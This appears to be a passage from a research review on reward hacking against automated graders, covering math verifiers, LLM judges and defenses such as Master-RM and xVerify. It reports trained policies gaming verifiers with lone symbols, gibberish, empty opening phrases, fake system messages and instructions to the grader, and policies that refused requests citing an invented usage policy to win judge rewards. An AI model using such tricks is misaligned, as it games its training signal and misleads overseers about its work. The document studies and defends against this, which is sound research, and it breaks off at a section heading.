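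Later work with language models also found that listing answers or hedging seldom raises scores. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had models write answers that began with the correct answer and later contradicted it, or that hedged between possibilities when unsure. Four language models graded these against reference answers, and the manipulated answers generally scored no higher than ordinary ones and often lower. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a small model that gave inflated scores on some questions. Manipulation raised individual scores more often when the grader could award partial credit than when it had to choose between correct and incorrect, partly because any increase on the partial-credit scale counted as a success, however small.

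Restating the case may no longer earn marks either, at least when used as padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, added a sentence restating the scenario to 545 answers in a test of personal and professional skills. The average score from their grader, built on GPT-5-series models, rose only from 3.11 to 3.12 out of 5. The comparison with ACTA is loose, because the padded responses still contained the original answers, which could earn marks on their own.

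### What real examinees would do

In *Managing What We Can Measure* (2014), Higgins and Heilman argued that testing organisations should estimate how easily a grader can be gamed before using it. Simulation makes that possible, but it can't show how often examinees would try each strategy or how well they would carry it out.

Mee and colleagues doubt that many examinees would copy words at random. In the multiple-choice versions of the questions, only 1% on average chose the least popular wrong option, which suggests that very few guessed blindly. Most use partial knowledge, and the simulated strategy closest to that is listing several answers.

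Even so, a real examinee could not expect the 43.5% success rate, because every simulated list included a correct answer. Suppose an examinee is certain that one of two diagnoses is right and thinks them equally likely. Picking one earns the mark half the time. Before the adversarial training, listing both would have earned it 43.5% of the time if ACTA accepted such pairs at its average rate, so picking one was better. With three equally likely diagnoses, listing all three would have been better, because picking one earns the mark only a third of the time. After the training, the success rate for lists was 4.1%, which makes listing the worse choice in both cases.

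Real examinees also change their behaviour when the grader changes. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how some people taking the testing company Pearson's English test memorise essay templates with gaps to fill in. Pearson built a detector for these templates, but detection rates fell steadily after the first release, as online advisers noticed that the "algorithm had changed" and recommended new templates. Each later release raised the rate, and then it fell again. A fixed set of simulated answers can't reproduce this adaptation, and even the held-out test only covers strategies that the same researchers thought of.

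Real gaming is also harder to label than simulated gaming. When two of Pearson's raters judged whether 4,000 essays used templates, they agreed on only 77%, partly because raters often recognise a template only after seeing it several times. The medical board's real answers probably contain little gaming, since each examinee answered only one or two of these questions. Suen and colleagues intended human experts to review examinees near or below the pass mark. That review would catch some of the false positives that matter most, and could also supply real examples of gaming for later training.

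## Mathematics verifiers and the gibberish that models learned to submit

A policy in training adapts to its grader much as Pearson's test-takers did, but within days, and the developer can read every answer it submits. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained policies against several verifiers of mathematical answers and tracked what the policies learned to write. The verifier that failed worst had scored higher on a fixed test than the model they made it from.

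### Correct answers that rules reject

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to compare an answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues tested three popular verifiers of this kind on language models' answers to problems from four collections. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with two people's (a kappa of 0.93).

When the rules graded answers from a strong reasoning model, about 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct (precision). The share of correct answers they accepted (recall) was lower. The simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings, had an average recall of 86%. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92% and 93%.

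Some of these rejections come from trivial formatting, as in Xin's rewrites, but avoiding others requires understanding the question. The answers 0.5π and 90° are the same if the question asks for an angle, but different if it asks for a length. In one case, the rules rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 when the reference answer was the same quantity written with the symbol for "*n* choose 4".

Recall fell as the models writing the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues say this is because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers. On the hardest collection, the simplest verifier's recall was 78%, and on a set of general science questions, the three verifiers' recall was only 35% to 58%. The decline is a problem for training because an improving policy will write more correct answers that the rules reject.

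### Rules first, then a language model

A language model can convert units or rearrange a formula without a rule for each case, but small models make mistakes on easy comparisons. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, accepted only about 76% of correct answers when used alone, well below the share that the better rules accepted.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average recall rose from 92.9% to 95.7%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.0%.

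A hybrid verifier accepts any answer that either its rules or its language model accepts, so the rules can't stop it from accepting nonsense. When the rules reject a random string, the hybrid passes it to the language model.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the policy against each verifier. The first two columns of results below show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training on two different problem collections. The last column shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, after training on general science. Scores for trained models come from the best checkpoint of each run.

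| Verifier used in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the researchers' own fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The hybrid with the untrained model gained 2.3 points over rules alone and took 25.7% more training time. With one reported run per verifier, that gain could be partly luck. But the hybrid with General-Verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned, also beat the rules on all three collections. Gupta and Joshi list a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from another verifier that applies rules first and then a model.

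The gain is a little surprising, because about a third of the answers that the rules rejected and the untrained model accepted were wrong. These errors were probably scattered, like the random ones that did little harm in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

### A better test score and a collapsed policy

The last row of the table is the study's central result. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to get a verifier that would recognise more correct answers. They collected a stronger model's answers to 1,000 problems and had GPT-4o label them. The small model then judged each answer several times, and the researchers trained it on the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, about 20,000 of them.

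On the fixed test, this raised the model's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% among answers that the rules had rejected.

The new verifier seemed to work for about 450 iterations of training on DeepscaleR. Then the training reward surged, while the policy's accuracy on the benchmarks fell and eventually collapsed. The policy had begun to submit either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. The same thing happened at about iteration 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about iteration 200 on general science. The science run's best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained policy.

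The verifier's written reasoning shows how it accepted a lone brace when the reference answer was 0.3. It interpreted the brace as the set {0.3}, treated a one-number set as equivalent to the number, and passed the answer. It had taken the 0.3 from the reference, much as GPT-4 had credited medical examinees with a diagnosis that GPT-4 worked out itself. For random characters, the verifier gave even less reasoning. It copied out the string and declared it equivalent to the reference.

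All the answers in the fine-tuning data were a strong model's attempts at the problem, so they probably included almost nothing like a lone brace. The same is true of the fixed test. Fine-tuning may also have made the verifier more likely to accept a meaningless string by teaching it to look for equivalence between answers that look different.

The comparison with the untrained model is flawed, though, because the two models had different prompts. The untrained model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned model's prompt included the original question but not that instruction, so some of the new weakness may come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

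### Comparing the training reward with a second reward

To check for hacking, Huang and colleagues needed what Moya and colleagues call an audit, so they used GPT-4o as an "oracle", a separate grader whose scores play no part in training. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them, and compared the two average rewards. If the oracle is right about every answer, then

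training reward − oracle reward = share of answers wrongly accepted − share of answers wrongly rejected

If the verifier wrongly accepts 30% of all the policy's answers and wrongly rejects 2%, the gap is 0.28. With the fine-tuned verifier on DeepscaleR, the two rewards stayed close until about iteration 450 and then separated sharply. On general science the gap reached about 0.2. The two kinds of error can cancel, so a verifier with a gap of zero may still make mistakes. A sudden widening of the gap is much more informative, because ordinary errors rarely change that fast.

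One reason to train on the worse grader is cost. The policy wrote 8,192 answers per iteration, and grading them all with GPT-4o would have cost far more than grading 1,000 at each checkpoint. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tried a compromise, using a perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step rescued runs that would otherwise have stopped improving. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and in most cases the policy still produced the trick alongside correct work.

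The comparison also fails if the oracle shares the verifier's weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on open-ended requests, and used that model as the oracle. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to earn very high oracle rewards by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. One such policy, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The researchers discovered the oracle's error by reading the answers.

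An exact oracle avoids this problem where one exists. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks in which a program computes the true reward for every answer, taking into account whether the policy decided for the right reason. With one deliberately weakened verifier, the policy earned less true reward in every replication run. No such program exists for open-ended writing, and in mathematics one exists only for answers in a form that the program can compare.

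### Thirteen kinds of nonsense

After seeing what the policy found, Huang and colleagues defined a broader set of 13 kinds of worthless answers, including symbols, gibberish, bare claims to be correct, fake system messages and instructions to the grader. They tested each verifier with one answer of each kind on each of 471 problems, a total of 6,123 wrong answers. The table gives the false positive rates for some of the verifiers. An "empty explanation" claims that the answer is correct and mentions a proof or check without giving one.

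| Verifier | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Empty explanation | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writes out reasoning* | | | | |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
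| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| *Gives a direct verdict* | | | | |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Larger models generally did better, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B had an average false acceptance rate of only 1.2%, but it still accepted 10.0% of the imitation system messages. The mathematical version of the same size had an average rate ten times as high.

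These rates don't closely match what policies exploited in training. Fine-tuning roughly halved the acceptance of gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used against the fine-tuned verifier. That verifier was most vulnerable to claims of authority (35.0%) and imitation system messages (32.5%), which were not among the policy's main tricks. General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of gibberish, but no policy exploited it in any of the three collections. The untrained model also had many weaknesses that its policy never exploited.

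### Verifiers that give a direct verdict

The two xVerify models, which answer "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning first, resisted almost all of the strange answers. Huang and colleagues offer two reasons. A verifier that writes out its reasoning can make a mistake there before it reaches the verdict, as happened with the brace, while one that answers directly writes no intermediate text for a strange answer to disrupt. Training on a two-way decision may also focus the model on what separates right answers from wrong ones.

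They tested this with another training run on DeepscaleR, using xVerify-3B as the second part of the hybrid. The gap between training and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004 at the reported checkpoints, which run to iteration 550, about 100 iterations past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high school students, rose from 6.9 to 21.7.

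This is good evidence for using xVerify, but weaker evidence for direct verdicts in general, because xVerify also had much better training data. Its 43,204 training examples came from 15 models and 17 question sets (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *xVerify*). People rechecked the harder mathematics labels and those on which GPT-4o disagreed with itself, and the researchers added equivalent forms of answers and many phrasings of the final sentence. The fine-tuned verifier that failed was trained on one model's answers to 1,000 problems. Qwen2.5-72B also somewhat weakens the case for direct verdicts, since it writes out its reasoning and was still hard to fool.

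On open-ended requests, judges in Liu and colleagues' study that gave a score without reasoning still led to the usual reward hacking: the training reward rose while the oracle reward fell. Those judges scored quality without a reference answer, which gives a policy far more room to exploit them than a comparison of two numbers does. To isolate the effect of the verdict's form in mathematics, someone would need to train the same model to give verdicts with and without reasoning, using the same labels and prompt.

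### A training run as a search

Nobody at the start of the study had listed a lone brace as a weakness. The policy found it by writing answers and repeating whatever earned a reward, at 8,192 answers per iteration, or about 3.7 million over 450 iterations. Any weakness found this way is one that a policy can reach, which isn't guaranteed for the weaknesses on a hand-written list. Most of the tricks on Huang and colleagues' list may never matter to a policy like theirs.

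Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which trick a policy finds first. They multiplied how often the policy produces each trick by how often the verifier accepts it:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × false positive rate for the trick

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 1% of answers and succeeds 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 4% of answers and succeeds only 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so it should spread first.

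They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven verifiers. The policy almost never produced the tricks by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained them at chosen rates. The policy exploited the verifier in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12. Ranking the tricks by false positive rate alone identified the right one in only six.

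This helps explain why the policy didn't exploit the untrained verifier in Huang and colleagues' runs. They guessed that the policy wasn't strong enough. Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both verifiers on hard problems. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained one in one of three, the only one of those three in which a trick's exposure was high enough. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%. But Lyu and colleagues kept the original prompts, so this result doesn't settle how much the missing instruction mattered.

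All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. If the verifier accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a relative score of about 2.5, but if it accepts five, each gets only about 0.7. A trick that works on a problem the policy can't solve is therefore reinforced much more strongly. A developer who wants a training run to expose a verifier's errors should use problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

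The search takes a lot of computation. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs occupied 32 high-end processors for about three days, or roughly 2,300 processor-hours. Lyu and colleagues' checks of their verifiers took about 12 hours on a single, much cheaper processor. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) also argues for testing before training, and describes a program that feeds generated answers to a faulty verifier and a strict one and records where they differ. Unlike a training run, these tests find only the kinds of trick that somebody thought to include.

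A training run reveals a verifier's false positives but hardly any of its false negatives, because a policy that gets no reward for correct answers in a certain form stops writing them that way. Finding false negatives takes another method, such as reading many judgments, as was done for a later verifier, CompassVerifier. A run without problems is also weak evidence of safety. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs, identical except for their random seeds, collapsed, so a developer who tried only one could easily have missed the problem.

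A run also doesn't produce a varied set of corner cases. Once a trick succeeds, the policy uses it for nearly everything and stops exploring, so Lyu and colleagues' runs each turned up only one or two. Huang and colleagues used the two tricks they found to design a test but did not retrain the verifier on them, whereas the developers of another grader, Master-RM, did train theirs on empty opening phrases. Retraining on one trick at a time could be slow. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning trick by rule in two runs and started again, the policy found a different one, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

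Some newer verifiers can still be fooled. Lyu and colleagues checked two from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of the tricks, but Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone brace as correct on 84.7% of the problems.

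## Empty opening phrases and the grader trained to reject them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that wrote only the opening words of a solution, such as "Thought process:", a much more ordinary trick than the lone braces and gibberish in Huang and colleagues' runs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues then trained a grader, Master-RM, on data that included 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence. Master-RM rejects nearly all such phrases, but so does a model trained in the same way without the truncated solutions.

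### The collapsed run

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger from the same family. For each of about 30,000 questions, the policy wrote four answers. The judge compared each with a reference answer and output YES or NO. Early in training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and stayed that short. The policy's statistical distance from its starting point, which developers routinely track, also rose sharply. Someone tracking either measure, and not only the reward, would have noticed a problem.

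Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and nearly all the rest with one of a dozen similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

One of their example questions is about Ali, who has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. The reference answer is 71, but a judge can accept the single word "Solution" as a match.

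A policy can easily find this trick. Most of its solutions already begin with some such phrase, so it only has to stop early, whereas it would hardly ever write a lone brace. In Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula, the phrase probably starts with both a high frequency and a high false positive rate.

### Ten empty answers and twelve judges

To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten answers with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases, including "Solution" and its translations into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five collections, three in mathematics and two covering many subjects, which made more than 180,000 wrong answers for each judge. The table gives the average false positive rate and the highest rate that any one phrase reached on a single collection.

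| Judge | Year | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 2024 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 2025 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 2024 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on ordinary answers | 2025 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
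| Master-RM, 32B | 2025 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM, 7B | 2025 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates say little about the best current ones.

The averages understate the danger in training, because a policy can exploit a single phrase that works. General-Verifier's average was below 10%, but the model accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME competition problems. The weakness also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 28.2% of the empty answers on AIME problems but only 0.7% on one of the multi-subject collections. GPT-4o accepted more of them on primary school arithmetic (21.5%) than on the AIME (3.6%).

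The general-purpose models accepted empty answers even though their prompt included an instruction to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. An instruction alone is therefore a weak defence, at least for models of this generation.

Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had four models write out their reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Huang and colleagues had suggested that direct verdicts are harder to fool, which held here for the smaller Qwen model but not the larger one, although the majority vote may also have affected the results.

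### Larger judges were not always safer

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's, so it was useless as a grader. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

They hypothesize that the smallest model compares strings literally and outputs NO for anything that looks different. On this account, the next sizes detect rough similarity in meaning but can't check it, so they output YES too often. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters can compare answers carefully. The largest ones may solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one.

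In July 2025, the researchers wrote that they had observed the largest models doing this. The later version of *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is more cautious, reporting that Claude 4 sometimes did this and that other models did so infrequently.

The later version also includes a partial test of the hypothesis. The researchers removed the question from the prompt so that the judge couldn't solve it, leaving only the answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of high school competition problems. These results fit the hypothesis. But on NaturalReasoning, a collection of open questions from many fields, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must have led the judge to accept empty answers there. Removing the question also helped the 7-billion-parameter model,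 which supposedly doesn't try to solve the question when grading.

Llama 3 8B accepted six times as many empty answers as Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost the same size, so size isn't the main difference between the judges.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when grading mathematics, and doing so cautiously elsewhere. Even in mathematics this has a drawback, because some answers, such as 90° and 0.5π, match only for certain questions.

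### Twenty thousand first sentences

Master-RM builds on a public dataset of 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had released. Each item has a question, a reference answer, a response written by Qwen2.5-7B, and a verdict of YES or NO. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that accepted "Thought process:" in the collapsed run. Zhao and colleagues added to this dataset in four steps:

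1. They drew 20,000 of the questions at random.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, write a new step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO.

The researchers added the new items to the original ones, for a total of 180,000, and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the whole set in a single pass. Each batch of 128 items contained about 14 truncated solutions on average.

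Training lowered the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over both sets:

loss = −Σ log P(y | q, r, a*), over all items (q, r, a*, y) in D_orig ∪ D_aug

Here q is the question, r the response, a* the reference answer and y the label. D_orig is the original 160,000 items, D_aug is the 20,000 added ones, and P is the probability the model assigns to the label.

In one added item, Mr. Wang insures property worth 120,000 yuan at an annual premium of 5% of that amount, and the question asks for the premium, which is 6,000 yuan. GPT-4o-mini's first sentence restates the task and ends "we start by identifying the insured amount," and the label is NO.

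Suppose the model gives NO a probability of 0.2, so it would probably accept the sentence. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training raises the probability of NO, and at 0.99 the loss is only 0.01. With two possible verdicts, the gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, so it is 80 times larger at 0.2 than at 0.99. Once the model reliably rejects such sentences, further examples of them barely change it.

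The sentence about the premium is fluent, relevant and sensible as the start of a solution, so a grader can't learn to reject it by spotting odd text, as it could with random letters. It has to detect that the answer is missing, or at least learn what an introduction looks like.

### When NO is the wrong label

The blanket label is correct only if the first sentence never contains the answer. That is nearly always true for arithmetic with several steps, but it is a less safe assumption for questions with a short factual answer, because a model may state the answer first and then explain it. One of the sampled items appears to ask whether a statement about factors and multiples is true, and a solution could easily begin with the verdict. Another truncated solution restates the equations given in the problem, which would be correct if the question asked for them.

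Asking for a step-by-step solution makes early answers less common, and the examples that Zhao and colleagues print are all harmless. But they don't report how many of the 20,000 sentences contain the reference answer. They could find many of these with a simple text search, then drop them or have someone check them.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used a program to look for phrases that Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics grader, accepts by mistake. The program returned 526 phrases, but 491 of them contained the reference answer to one of the test questions, which the judge had correctly recognised. Labelling all 526 as wrong would have taught a grader to reject correct answers. Omni-Judge tends to produce plausible answers when it generates text, so introductions to solutions should contain far fewer answers.

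A few wrong labels would also do less harm here than in ACTA, which copies the score of a single neighbour. Master-RM learns from all 180,000 items, so scattered mistakes have little influence. A more serious risk is that Master-RM might learn to reject anything short. The original data probably protect against this, because its prompt describes the response as only the final step of a solution, which suggests that many correct responses are short too.

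The evidence on false negatives is reassuring but comes from an easy test. When Li and colleagues gave Master-RM correct answers made directly from the reference answers, it accepted 99.75% of them. The same model without the added training accepted 99.25%.

### How much the added answers contributed

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the contrast between Master-RM's average false positive rate of 0.1% and the 66.8% or 14.6% of general-purpose models. The better comparison is with the model that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the original 160,000 items, without the truncated solutions. Its average false positive rate was already 1.1%.

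Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 12.6%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary graded answers, which were not designed to stop this trick. They account for 11.5 points and the truncated solutions for one, though the split is approximate because the untuned model had a slightly different prompt.

It's a little surprising that training on ordinary data helped so much, since Qwen2.5-72B, which labeled the data, was itself easy to fool. The smaller model learned to grade ordinary answers as Qwen2.5-72B did without learning its tendency to accept empty ones. The original data probably contained few empty answers, so the smaller model had few wrong labels on them to copy.

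The truncated solutions helped where there was room for improvement. On four of the five collections, the unaugmented model accepted at most 0.1% of the empty answers on average. On NaturalReasoning it accepted 5.2%, while Master-RM accepted 0.7%. Acceptance of blanks and punctuation marks on NaturalReasoning also fell, from 6.4% to 1.0%, even though all the added items were sentences. Acceptance of opening phrases fell by about the same proportion.

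That reduction could matter in training. The unaugmented model accepted a blank answer on 11.5% of the 5,000 NaturalReasoning questions. At that rate, a blank answer might earn more reward than a real attempt on questions that a policy solves less than a tenth of the time. Master-RM accepted a blank answer on 0.1% of the questions. The wrong answer it accepted most often was a lone colon, at 2.9%.

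The larger, 32-billion-parameter Master-RM did less well on NaturalReasoning, accepting 3.6% of the empty answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report a model of this size fine-tuned without the truncated solutions, so the effect of the added data at this size is unknown.

### Ordinary grading and a fallible standard

A grader that rejected everything would also have a false positive rate of zero, so Zhao and colleagues had to show that Master-RM could still grade real answers. In the first version of the paper, they used 2,500 ordinary answers and took GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Master-RM's agreement score was 0.96, the same as the unaugmented model's.

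GPT-4o is a doubtful standard for this purpose because it accepted 14.6% of the empty answers itself. The test also can't show whether a judge accepts empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of them but still had an agreement score of 0.95, so a developer choosing a judge by this measure would have seen almost no difference between it and Master-RM.

The later version adds better evidence. Five of the researchers graded 500 answers without help from language models, and their majority verdict became the standard. The first column of figures gives each judge's kappa against that standard. The last two give its accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers, and on the harder part of that test.

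| Judge | Kappa with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| The same base model without truncated solutions | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.15% | 84.30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.30% | 78.30% |

Training on the truncated solutions made little difference to ordinary grading, with a small loss on one test and a small gain on another. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training, however, lowered accuracy on unaltered answers by about three points.

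### Phrases nobody had listed

People chose the ten test phrases, partly from what the collapsed policy had written. Zhao and colleagues also used a program to find more. They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and single words from a simplified Wikipedia, a dictionary database, and worked solutions to mathematics problems. The program then ranked these entries by how similar in meaning they were to a known phrase, comparing vectors as ACTA does with examination answers. For each of three English phrases, the researchers picked two of the five closest entries at random.

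They tried the six new phrases on GPT-4o. On primary school arithmetic, it accepted them 26.3% of the time on average, compared with 38.3% for the three phrases they came from. So a search by meaning finds phrases that work, but somewhat less well than the originals. It's also limited to phrases similar in meaning to tricks that somebody already knows, so a search starting from "Solution" would be unlikely to find a lone brace.

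Zhao and colleagues didn't report Master-RM's results on these six phrases, which would have been a useful test of whether its training carries over. Li and colleagues later ran a broader test of that kind. Their program searches for short, natural phrases that general-purpose models wrongly accept, without needing a list of known tricks, and in many cases it found hundreds. They then tried the phrases on Master-RM and on the unaugmented model. In the table below, a question counts as a failure if any one of the phrases gets a YES, so the rates aren't comparable with the averages above.

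| Question set | Ten known phrases: unaugmented | Ten known phrases: Master-RM | New phrases: unaugmented | New phrases: Master-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| Primary school arithmetic | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Many subjects | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

The 20,000 truncated solutions made almost no difference on the new phrases. Both models resisted the phrases far better than the general-purpose judges, most of which failed on more than 90% of questions, and nearly all of that resistance came from ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers attached the phrases to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, neither model accepted any.

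The test doesn't include NaturalReasoning, the one collection where the truncated solutions had clearly helped. The search also ran on other models, so a search aimed directly at Master-RM might find more weaknesses.

Li and colleagues describe Master-RM as trained on the ten known phrases, but according to Zhao and colleagues, none of the ten appears in its training data. This matters because Li and colleagues also retrained Omni-Judge on the ten phrases and found that this worked less well than training on a varied selection of new ones. That result counts against training on a short fixed list, but it doesn't test training on truncated solutions.

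### Newer judges and new training runs

The ten phrases still worked on newer general-purpose judges. At least one of the ten succeeded against Qwen3-30B, released in 2025, on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model also released in 2025, the range was 42% to 92%.

Li and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples, half of them correct. This is the closest thing to a trial of Zhao and colleagues' approach on a newer judge. The wrong half mixed bare phrases from their search, phrases placed inside plausible solutions, and realistic wrong answers. The correct half presented the reference answer in untidy forms. Both halves contained odd-looking text, so the judge couldn't predict the label from oddness alone, much as shuffled answers kept misspellings from predicting a zero in Ding and colleagues' study.

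Before retraining, at least one phrase from a set found on other families of models fooled Qwen3-30B on 98.3% of questions. Retraining reduced this to 0.4%. But when the researchers ran the search again and collected 3,954 new phrases, at least one of them fooled the retrained model on 10.25% of questions.

They also trained policies against the judge, which Zhao and colleagues had not done with Master-RM. The policy was a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learning to solve MATH problems. In the runs that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten collapsed, but none of ten did with the retrained judge. The average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 655 to 42, out of 8,000, and the share of correct answers rose from 15.4% to 19.0%.

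Most of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were completely empty. Across these runs and a similar set on arithmetic, the number of empty answers accepted fell from 11,594 to 74 after retraining, although the retraining had concentrated on short phrases. The training carried over to a related kind of worthless answer, as it did with Master-RM and punctuation marks.

A stronger policy, which gets more reward from trying to solve the problem, relied on the trick less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge accepted 96 to 191 wrong answers per run, below the 200 that Li and colleagues count as a collapse.

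General-Verifier shows that testing a verifier on a fixed list of phrases can't replace training a policy against it. In Li and colleagues' test, their new phrases fooled General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of questions in every set, a lower rate than Master-RM's on three of the four. Yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. Their solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier generated an answer in its own reasoning and accepted it. Huang and colleagues' policies never exploited the same verifier, but they were larger, and the verifier graded only answers that a set of rules had already rejected.

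Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM to reject solutions that break off early, so it might well have done better here. But in their survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi list training on truncated solutions as tested only offline, on fixed sets of answers. Repeating the collapsed run with Master-RM as the judge would show whether a policy can still find a phrase that the judge accepts.

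## Reading thousands of judgments to find a verifier's errors

Zhao and colleagues knew what to train Master-RM against because a policy had already found the trick. People who read a verifier's judgments on ordinary answers can find errors that nobody was looking for, including correct answers that the verifier rejects. But most judgments are right, so someone has to choose which ones to read. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 1.3 million answers and had experts check about 5,000 of them. The experts' notes became training examples for the CompassVerifier model, and many of the checked answers became VerifierBench, a test for verifiers.

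### From 1.3 million answers to 5,000

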